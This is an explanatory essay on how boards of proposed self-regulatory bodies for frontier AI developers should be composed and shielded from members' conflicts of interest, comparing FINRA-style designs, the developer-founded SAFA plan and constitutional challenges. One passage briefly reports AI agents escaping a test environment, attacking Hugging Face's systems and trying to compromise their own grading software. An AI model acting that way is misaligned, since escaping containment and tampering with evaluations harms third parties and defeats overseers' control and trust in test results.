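# Board composition and conflicts of interest in self-regulatory bodies for AI

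## How a self-regulatory body works and where members' interests enter

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, funded by the firms in an industry, that writes and enforces rules for them. The United States has relied on SROs in securities trading since the 1930s. Congress has also used them for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. FINRA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the SRO for US brokerage firms. In 2026 AI developers, officials and scholars proposed similar bodies for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Such a body would set pre-launch standards, which are the tests a model must pass or the safeguards it must have before release. Much of the argument over these proposals concerns the board: how many seats should go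 to people from the AI companies, how many to people with no business tie to them, and how to keep company people from steering the body toward their employers' interests.

Most American SROs answer to a government agency that approves their rules and can review or overturn their decisions. For FINRA, that agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas, who researches the legal design of AI governance, considers three features essential to supervised self-regulation: firms must join, the industry pays, and the agency can direct or veto what the SRO does. The SRO's rules then have the force of law for its members. A firm can appeal a penalty to the agency and then to a federal court.

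A set of promises among companies falls well short of a self-regulatory body. On September 29, 2026, executives of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed their firms to internal controls, outside audits and review by a committee of each company's own board. The accord carries no penalties and gives no agency the job of checking compliance, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027. Each company still hires its own auditor, and no common body has the power to bind them all. In June, BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) made a similar distinction, arguing that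 accountability takes standards, transparency and independent evaluation as well as an exchange of information. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has some stake in the distinction.

### Who joins and who pays

Every US brokerage firm must belong to a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, an applicant agrees to obey the body's rules and sanctions and to pay whatever dues it sets. FINRA can suspend or cancel the membership of a firm that falls behind on its payments, after 15 days' written notice. Compulsory membership covers firms that would not join a voluntary body. When investment banks set up a voluntary association of securities dealers in 1936, only about 1,700 of the country's 6,000 dealers joined, according to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004).

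Someone has to decide which AI companies count as frontier developers. Thomas would start with any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating point operations, a measure of the computation used in training. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without being able to vote on them.

The by-laws also require FINRA to allocate its fees equitably among those who pay them. Income from fines goes through separate accounts, with restrictions on its use, as Mondo Visione reported after FINRA's first board meeting of 2026. This weakens any temptation to fine firms in order to cover running costs, but not the temptation to go easy on a firm whose fees the budget depends on.

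### What the board decides

FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for "public governors", 10 for people from the industry and one for the chief executive. A public governor is what the AI debate calls an independent member, a person with no material business tie to a regulated firm. (The by-laws allow between 16 and 25 governors, which may be why Thomas counts 12 public ones.) Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, by size of firm, and the board appoints the other three. Public governors must outnumber industry governors, but they hold only half the seats. If every governor attends and the chief executive sides with the industry, a proposal that only the public governors support fails on a tie.

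Staff draft the rules, a committee of the board makes recommendations, and the full board adopts the text, which then goes to the SEC. In the AI version that Thomas sketches, technical staff would write the tests, and the board would accept them or send them back.

The board also oversees inspections and penalties, mostly indirectly. At FINRA, a subsidiary called FINRA Regulation examines and disciplines firms day to day, and the board committee that oversees this work stays out of individual enforcement matters. An AI board might be more involved in individual cases, since Thomas would let a developer appeal an adjudicated decision to it.

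The board also approves the annual spending plan and any change in fees, which determines how many examiners the body can employ and how good they are. Finally, the board hires the chief executive, who runs the staff between meetings. This power can matter more than any single vote, because a chief executive who expects the board to dislike a hard case may never bring it.

### Why an industry gets the job

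The reasons for giving an industry this much power over its own rules are mostly practical. According to the SEC's 2004 review, Congress thought that policing the securities business from Washington would cost too much. In 1938 legislators warned that it would mean more branch offices and "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law". They also wanted people who understood trading to be involved in the rulemaking, and an SRO could hold firms to standards of fair dealing above the legal minimum.

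Industry money also pays for more inspections, as FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, argued early in the job. Cook explained in *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?* that the SEC or FINRA examines every member firm at least once every four years, and that FINRA examines new firms within a year of their joining. Steady fees let the body plan long investments that a yearly appropriation from Congress might not sustain.

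Thomas applies the argument to AI and adds that insiders can write rules faster than an agency can. An SRO can also pay enough to hire good AI engineers, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year. Congress could, in principle, let an agency pay such salaries, collect fees from the industry and skip the slower steps of federal rulemaking. Thomas concedes this but replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator that combination of powers, while it has repeatedly given it to SROs. The strength of this reply depends on how likely Congress is to keep following that pattern.

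### Four ways a member's interest can bend a decision

A person has a conflict of interest when their own or their employer's gain could sway a decision they make for the public. Industry members of an SRO board are regularly in this position. The SEC calls the conflict "inherent" in self-regulation and says that, if unchecked, it leads to poorly targeted rules, fewer rules, and weak enforcement against members. In the worst case, the result is capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates rather than the public.

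The simplest way for members' interests to enter is through a weak rule. Suppose the board of an AI body must set a pass mark for a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Industry members argue for a mark that all their companies' current models already meet. The board adopts it, and every company announces that it complies without having changed anything.

A strict rule can also serve a member's interest if it burdens rivals more. If the board required a six-month evaluation by 200 specialists before any launch, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a startup with one promising model would run out of money waiting. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made this complaint about a plan for AI legislation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and said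 that its fixed costs suited large labs, according to the Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei was asking for a law rather than an SRO, but the worry applies more strongly where the large labs vote on the rules. It also applies to deciding who counts as a member, since that determines who bears the costs and who gets a vote. Thomas would therefore leave that decision to the supervisor. Thomas is less worried about the burden on startups because the costs of taking part are small beside the cost of training a frontier model. That argument covers startups that train such models, but not the many firms that build small custom ones, which were Sacks's main concern, if the rules ever apply to them.

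Funding is a third way for members' interests to enter, because the body may be lenient toward the firms that pay most. For example, if a developer that supplies 40 percent of the budget has a new model fail a security test two weeks before launch, staff might classify the failure as minor and accept a promise to fix it later, while making a small developer with the same result wait. At one securities exchange, the National Stock Exchange, a single member accounted for about 47 percent of transaction charges in 2003, up from 29 percent the year before. The SEC treated such figures as a sign that large members might gain influence over their regulators, not as proof that they had used it. An AI body's funding would start out more concentrated than that of most exchanges. If five members paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the budget.

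Members' interests can also enter through delay, without a bad rule or a favor to anyone. For example, industry members of a committee drafting a standard for models that can act on computer networks without supervision might ask for one more study, then a pilot, then a second round of comments. Each request is reasonable, but three such models could be on sale by the time the standard arrives. Thomas expects something like this by default, because an SRO under no outside pressure does best for its members by writing one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stopping.

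The four routes differ in who has a reason to object. Every developer on the board gains from a weak or late rule, so an outsider has to object. A rule that burdens rivals, or a favor to the biggest payer, leaves some other developer worse off, and that developer may complain if it has a seat or a vote. Thomas relies on this when arguing that members want their rivals scrutinized. The argument is fair for favoritism but does little to address weak or late rules.

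### The tools against it

The designers of SROs have seven main tools for keeping these interests in check, and most proposals combine several.

- Reserved independent seats guarantee a share of the votes to people without a business tie to a member. The rule in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* is that public governors must exceed industry governors in number.
- Control of nominations decides who fills those seats. FINRA's nominating committee must have at least as many public as industry governors, and its chief executive may not sit on it; even so, PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, from an association of lawyers who represent investors, objects that the industry keeps substantial control over the body.
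- Disclosure lets outsiders see a pattern that no single decision reveals. In 2004 the SEC proposed that SROs send it quarterly and annual reports on their examinations and enforcement, as Investment Executive's *SEC tackles SRO governance issues* reported.
- Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. Under FINRA's *Conflicts of Interest* rule, a governor with a conflict or bias may not take part in judging a case, but that duty covers adjudications and does not stop a governor from voting on a general rule that would help the governor's employer.
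- Functional separation puts enforcement under different people, reporting lines and budgets from the body's service to its members. The New York Stock Exchange did a version of this in 2003, when it created a chief regulatory officer who reported to a committee of independent directors.
- Neutral funding breaks the link between a firm's payments and its treatment. Thomas proposes a levy on the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, with upper and lower limits in the statute.
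- An outside supervisor can reject a weak rule, demand a missing one or punish the SRO itself. An SEC study in the early 1960s found that SROs tend to protect their members and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant oversight.

Each tool covers only part of the problem. Recusal, for instance, does little about delay, because a slow committee may not be handling any named party's case from which a member could withdraw. Neutral funding doesn't change who holds the votes. The SEC seems to have reasoned similarly in 2004, when it proposed combining boards with an independent majority, fully independent committees for nominations and regulatory oversight, and a separation of regulation from business, according to Posner's summary in *SEC Open Meeting*.

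### Three views on AI bodies

Proposals for AI differ mainly in how many of these tools they use and who would control them. Thomas, for example, favors a mixed board of independent and industry members under a government supervisor. Thomas says that Google, Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all backed FINRA-style plans with federal supervision.

Another view is that developers should found the body themselves instead of waiting for Congress. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

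Critics of both want public authorities in charge and no developers on the board that makes decisions. Several writers come close to this position. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that an SRO can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency.

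These camps disagree on four factual questions, and other industries have experience with each. The first is whether independent directors change a board's decisions or only its appearance. The second is who should choose and pay those directors, since someone who owes the seat to the industry may not stay independent for long. The third is whether a body can separate its enforcement staff from the members who fund it. The fourth is whether the body needs a supervisor, which the developers' own plan leaves out and the other two camps consider indispensable.

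## The case for a mixed board under a government supervisor

Supporters of a mixed board point to how Washington handled the most capable models in June 2026. The Commerce Department used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Thomas argues that delaying the design of a regulator will only bring more of "the episodic, reactive government action of the past two months", not freedom from regulation.

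Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls a self-regulatory organization under a government supervisor a "middle way" between over-regulation and no regulation. Thomas sees the independent members of the board as a guard against both capture by the companies and meddling by "a politically motivated supervisor".

This arrangement also addresses the problem of weak or late rules, which developers on the board have little reason to oppose. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the private body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot penalize a poor response. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers, so that it could demand a rule by a legal deadline and impose its own if the response fell short. Developers would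 have a reason to act because they would rather write a rule than have one imposed on them. The threat of an imposed rule works only if the supervisor employs people who could write a credible one, and the difficulty of hiring such people into government is a main reason for having an SRO.

The idea drew unusual support in July 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the version proposed by Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis. Even David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). This support makes a law easier to pass, but companies would also have welcomed the plan if they expected lenient treatment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making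 the reviews compulsory.

### Four designs

Google published its plan for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, on June 25, 2026. The board would combine independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions that Google does not specify. It would weigh safety against "the need for bold innovation and speed to market in a global race". That mandate is broader than keeping dangerous models off the market, and it would give an industry member a respectable reason to vote against a costly test.

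At first the FARO would have few standards of its own to enforce. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had done so. The developer could address the auditor's findings before the report became final and went to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as voluntary.

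Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, but the Frontier AI Standards Body he proposed on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would do more of the testing itself. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger called for one. Hassabis told Axios that independents should hold a majority on the board, including winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Industry, the government and open-source developers would also have seats.

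In mid-July, Bloomberg reported a third plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The report, reposted by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described an independent body that would answer to the SEC. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would set safety standards with Silicon Valley. Developers would therefore share the work with some of their customers, who stand to lose from an unsafe model. But the plan could still change, and officials had not decided what tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

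Thomas's design, published on July 30, is the most detailed.

| Design | Board | Supervisor | Who decides which models are "frontier" | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Independent and industry members, numbers open | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, for example | A federal standards institute or the body itself | Developer attests that it followed its own framework |
| Hassabis | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source seats | Federal, agency unnamed | The body itself | Voluntary review, later a compulsory pass |
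| Bessent plan | Not reported | SEC | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas | Independents ahead by two or three, industry members elected | A new agency within Commerce | The supervisor | Compulsory pass |

The designs differ most in who would decide which companies the rules cover. Hassabis would leave the decision to the body, and Google might too. That would give industry members the say over membership that Thomas wants to deny them.

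The case for Thomas's choice of supervisor is weaker. The SEC has more experience with SROs than any other agency, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's capacity for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Thomas would instead build an agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reported that the office was believed to have lost influence in power struggles within the administration.

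### Thomas's board, seat by seat

Under Thomas's plan, member developers would elect the industry governors instead of sending one each. A governor who needs rivals' votes would find it harder to push a rule that suits a single firm, and a seat for every company would make the board too large once it also had enough independents. Thomas accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat at the start to make a deal politically possible, with elections taking over once membership passes a number set in the statute. Elections would change little until membership grows well beyond a handful, since with five developers and four seats, only one developer would go without.

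Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Thomas wants them to resist capture and to counter voting blocs among companies that own stakes in one another, but disagrees with Hassabis about who they should be. Because technical staff would draft the rules, Thomas thinks the governors would need fluency in AI, judgment and a talent for adversarial oversight, and should resemble activist investors more than eminent academics. This would widen the pool of candidates, which matters because many of the best-known AI researchers work or have worked for developers.

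A governor who is independent when appointed may not remain so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former chief AI officials at federal agencies and a fellow of the council, warns of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest shift over time and the board's attention moves away from public priorities, even though the seat count stays the same. The article recommends funding the work of defining "safe" entirely from outside the AI industry, which goes further than Thomas's levy on computing providers.

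A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would need the approval of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas intends this rule to produce independents whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry governors block any candidate they dislike. The first independents would have no sitting governors to approve them, so the statute would have to name them or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

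The supervisor could veto a successful candidate, but candidates would not need its confirmation to take their seats. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new president would therefore face a board mostly chosen before the presidential election and could not dismiss its members. A hostile supervisor could still veto every replacement and let the seats empty one by one, a possibility Thomas does not discuss.

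When enforcement staff found a possible violation and the developer disagreed, the two sides would first try to settle on a remedy, and formal adjudication would be rare. A developer that lost could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The industry governors hearing an appeal to the board would work for the developer's direct competitors. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so a governor's employer may have no stake in a given case. With only five AI companies, nearly every governor's employer would have one. Recusal could therefore remove most industry governors from most appeals. That would protect the developer but leave the decision largely to people who were not chosen for their technical knowledge.

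### A private board as a shield from politics

Thomas also argues that a private board can now protect regulation from politics better than a government agency can. For decades, Congress tried to insulate bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by limiting the president's power to fire their members. The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of an FTC commissioner. Thomas reasons that because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, any agency that supervises AI will follow the party in power. The president cannot fire the directors of a private nonprofit. Independence would have to come from the board, so its membership matters more than it would in an SRO under an independent agency.

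The protection is partial, because the supervisor would approve the board's rules and budget and hear appeals from its decisions, and the president could fire the people who run the supervisor. A board could refuse to write a rule the White House wanted, but it could not put its own rule into force over the White House's objection. Thomas tries to limit the supervisor's power by confining its edits to subjects listed in the statute, requiring reasons and public comment, and allowing developers or the SRO to go to court. The Commerce Department would still keep its export controls, which stopped Anthropic's models in June. Hassabis's proposal for government representatives on the board would weaken the protection further, since those members would presumably answer to the president.

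Thomas offers no example of an SRO board resisting a determined president. The argument rests on legal structure, and the courts are still deciding how much of that structure the Constitution allows.

### The constitutional objection

FINRA, the model for all four designs, may itself be unlawful. Morgan (2026) argues this in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes FINRA in court. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint officials who exercise real executive power, usually with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president, a department head or a court appoint lesser officers alone. FINRA examines firms, enforces federal securities law and writes rules, but its officers are not appointed this way. Morgan concludes that a FINRA for AI would have the same defect.

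A separate objection relies on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency adequately supervises its use. The New Civil Liberties Alliance combines the two arguments in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), arguing that FINRA must obey the constitutional rules on appointments, due process and jury trials if it is a government body, and that the SEC must supervise it far more closely than it does if it is private.

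The group's example is Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalize him and his firm, the SEC took four more to decide the appeal, and a partial rehearing took another two. An appeal that slow would be useless to an AI developer whose model may be out of date within a year.

The two objections would affect an AI board differently. If a court found too little supervision, Congress could give the supervisor more power without changing the board's composition. If a court found that the board members were federal officers, the government would have to appoint them, so developers could no longer elect governors and the board could no longer choose its own independent members. The mixed board would then resemble an ordinary agency with industry experts on it.

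The leading case arose when FINRA sought to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred FINRA from doing so before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court treated expulsion as a special case because an expelled firm must close its securities business, and a later SEC ruling cannot undo the damage (*Notice & Comment*, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog). The court did not decide the Appointments Clause claim. Its judges split 2–1 on FINRA's wider powers, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

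On June 2, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). The Trump administration had urged the Court not to take the case, but it did not defend FINRA's structure. It argued only that a dispute over a preliminary order was a poor occasion to settle the question (Quinn Emanuel, *FINRA Under Fire*).

On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's whole complaint against FINRA and held that FINRA is a private entity whose officers need no presidential appointment, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reported. She lacked jurisdiction over Alpine's remaining claim, that it was entitled to a jury trial, and Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power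 Tossed* (2026). Other challenges continue, including a broker's request in October that the Supreme Court review FINRA's power to impose fines through its own disciplinary process (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

Horse racing has produced a sharper conflict among the courts. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that writes and enforces safety and anti-doping rules under the FTC. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the FTC had too little say over the rules. Congress responded by letting the FTC rewrite the rules, a power modeled on the SEC's over FINRA. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races*, all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

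The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit ruled in December 2025 that the FTC can control the Horseracing Authority's investigations and penalties through its power over the rules. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that reviewing a penalty afterwards is not supervision of the searches, subpoenas and charges that came before it. The Authority had pointed to FINRA as a precedent, but the court replied that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors, and that the FTC lacks these powers over the Authority.

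The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, and the Authority continues to operate in most racing states, though not in Louisiana or West Virginia. By July 2026 the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the Authority had signaled that it would seek review of the Fifth Circuit's ruling, according to FBT Gibbons. In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, the Fifth Circuit rejected an Appointments Clause challenge because the Authority is private. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* urged the Supreme Court to review that holding, arguing that the clause applies based on the power a body holds, whatever its legal form.

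Supporters of an AI body reply that careful design can satisfy the courts. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy describes the approach as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty" in the Washington Examiner (*Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). The private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action. A federal supervisor would approve or rewrite binding rules and review serious sanctions before they took effect. FINRA changed its own rules after the 2024 decision, and Hoefer takes its later win as evidence that such changes work. He would also have any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. This reply answers the complaint about supervision well, but it is weaker against the appointments claim, since closer review would not change who appointed the board.

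Thomas's design meets much of the Fifth Circuit's test. The supervisor could enforce the rules directly and punish the SRO for neglecting its duties. But Thomas would let only the board remove its members, and the court cited the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as one reason FINRA's position was stronger. Thomas's removal rule protects the board from the president but makes the design harder to defend in court, so Congress would probably have to give up some of that protection.

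A brokerage firm can usually keep trading while it appeals a fine, but a developer whose model fails a compulsory pre-launch test cannot sell that model during the appeal. If the appeal outlasted the model's commercial life, winning it would be worth little, and the developer could argue that the failed test was as irreversible as Alpine's expulsion. A supervisor might need to review contested failures within weeks, using staff who could evaluate the model themselves.

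### Why the federal route stalled

In late August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that administration officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for makers of state-of-the-art models, but that the draft had stalled. A similar fight in May suggests why it stalled.

That month, President Trump had been due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives, but the event was called off hours beforehand. Sacks and some executives had objected, and a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the president "just hates regulation". Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were surprised and unhappy, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks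 could severely disrupt the banking system. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that Sacks worried voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, even after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid compulsory licensing.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, which also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A body of the kind Hassabis proposed, with voluntary reviews that later become compulsory, would do what Sacks had feared in May. Sacks spoke well of Hassabis's plan in July, so this explanation is probably incomplete. But Claims Journal reported that after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model that month, Sacks also complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for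 government approval of models.

Signing the draft would not have created a regulator with binding powers. Thomas thinks only Congress can compel membership and give an SRO's rules the force of law. A president could go part of the way by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that shields developers from antitrust suits, and by making compliance with approved standards a condition of federal contracts. So when the draft stalled, supporters lost a trial run, and Hassabis lost his hope of having a body in operation before the end of the year.

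Later events moved away from their model. Trump called the accord of September 29 "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). One of its vice chairs, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out. The group's early work concerns how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun planning SAFA, which would have no government supervisor.

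By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the White House had revived the draft order. Congress remains the other route, and Democrats take control of the House in January. The leading bill there, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, much as Google's FARO would in its first years. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, are from opposite parties. On November 19 Trahan published an explanation of the bill under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On that reading, the bill would give developers less of the single national standard that Google wants from a federal body.

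## The case for a body the developers found themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. When the White House's draft order for one stalled, they decided to found their own, SAFA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the industry would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. White House officials encouraged this, telling the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took a larger part, 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story.

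The founders' first argument is urgency. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI model, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, and tried to compromise the software that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each judge such risks under their own safety frameworks. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, a Turkish report, describes SAFA as a way to agree on which incidents count as serious and what a company must then share. The companies could adopt such a rule as soon as they agreed on its wording.

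The fullest academic version of the argument is Gavoor's *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026). Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, first argues that the alternatives are weak. Congress is slow and divided. Recent Supreme Court decisions let companies challenge an agency's rule when it newly harms them, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Federal AI policy changes from one administration to the next, while states add their own differing rules. Gavoor concludes that industry self-regulation will become a primary way of governing AI in the near term.

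An industry body can also revise a technical standard whenever its members agree, which no legislature can do. In a passage quoted by City Journal, Gavoor warns that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". This argument is strong for test methods, which must change as models do, but weaker for pass marks. Members can agree quickly on how to measure a danger and still put off deciding how much is too much, and SAFA would have no supervisor to set a deadline.

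Under Gavoor's proposal, federal agencies could reward compliance through their purchasing, and Congress could later write successful standards into law and override conflicting state rules. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, also support private standards, as the best "second-best" option when ideal governance is out of reach. But they mean standards that companies, users and other interested groups write together in an open process, and three developers working in private would fall well short of that.

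Whether SAFA would be better than nothing depends on what would happen without it. Gavoor acknowledges that companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government intervention. A voluntary body could therefore delay a stronger one, as critics say the accountants' own oversight board did before it failed in 2002 after a quarter of a century. The harm looks small in the short run, since the leading House bill would not create a regulator of this kind anyway. It would grow if a later Congress were ready to act and the companies could point to SAFA as a reason to wait.

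### What the founders have planned

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that by late September the companies had modeled SAFA on FINRA and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. FINRA's authority comes from federal law and the SEC, but SAFA would have the backing of neither.

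SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests of new models by outside organizations before release;
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certifying the auditors who check them.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. According to 李, some members think CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they want SAFA to add its own tests. The two bodies could then duplicate each other's work, and no one has settled how they would divide it.

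The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Others under discussion for the top posts included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. 李 cautions that the working group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

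The candidates for scientific adviser show how hard it is to find experts without ties to the industry. Paul Christiano advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind one of the founders. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Amodei proposed in his essay that organizations such as METR place evaluators inside AI companies, and SAFA would certify outside evaluators. Barnes could therefore be advising on rules that METR would have to meet. An adviser has no vote, so neither tie would disqualify a candidate, but both would call for disclosure and recusal.

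Public reports don't give the number of seats on SAFA's board, the split between independent and industry members, or how either will be chosen. Dünya reported that the three founding companies were still discussing how to govern the body and what powers to give it. They have not announced a funding formula. Hassabis wrote that the body in his own July proposal would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

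The companies have also not said how SAFA would punish a member that broke its rules, and they have not settled who must join. Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, a power that Thomas would reserve for the supervisor. As of early December 2026, the founders had not publicly announced a chief executive, a board or a charter.

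### The Frontier Model Forum

The three founders already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum pays for safety research and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information among members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) observes that the public knows little about how the sharing works. According to Lawfare, the Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

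Representatives of the member companies govern the Forum. When it named its first executive director in 2023, it planned to appoint an advisory board within months, according to Mobile World Live's *heavyweights eye bolstered ai security with safety fund*. Advisers can criticize the companies' decisions but cannot outvote them. The Forum's research fund came closer to sharing control because its advisory committee was to include outside experts and grant specialists as well as people from AI companies.

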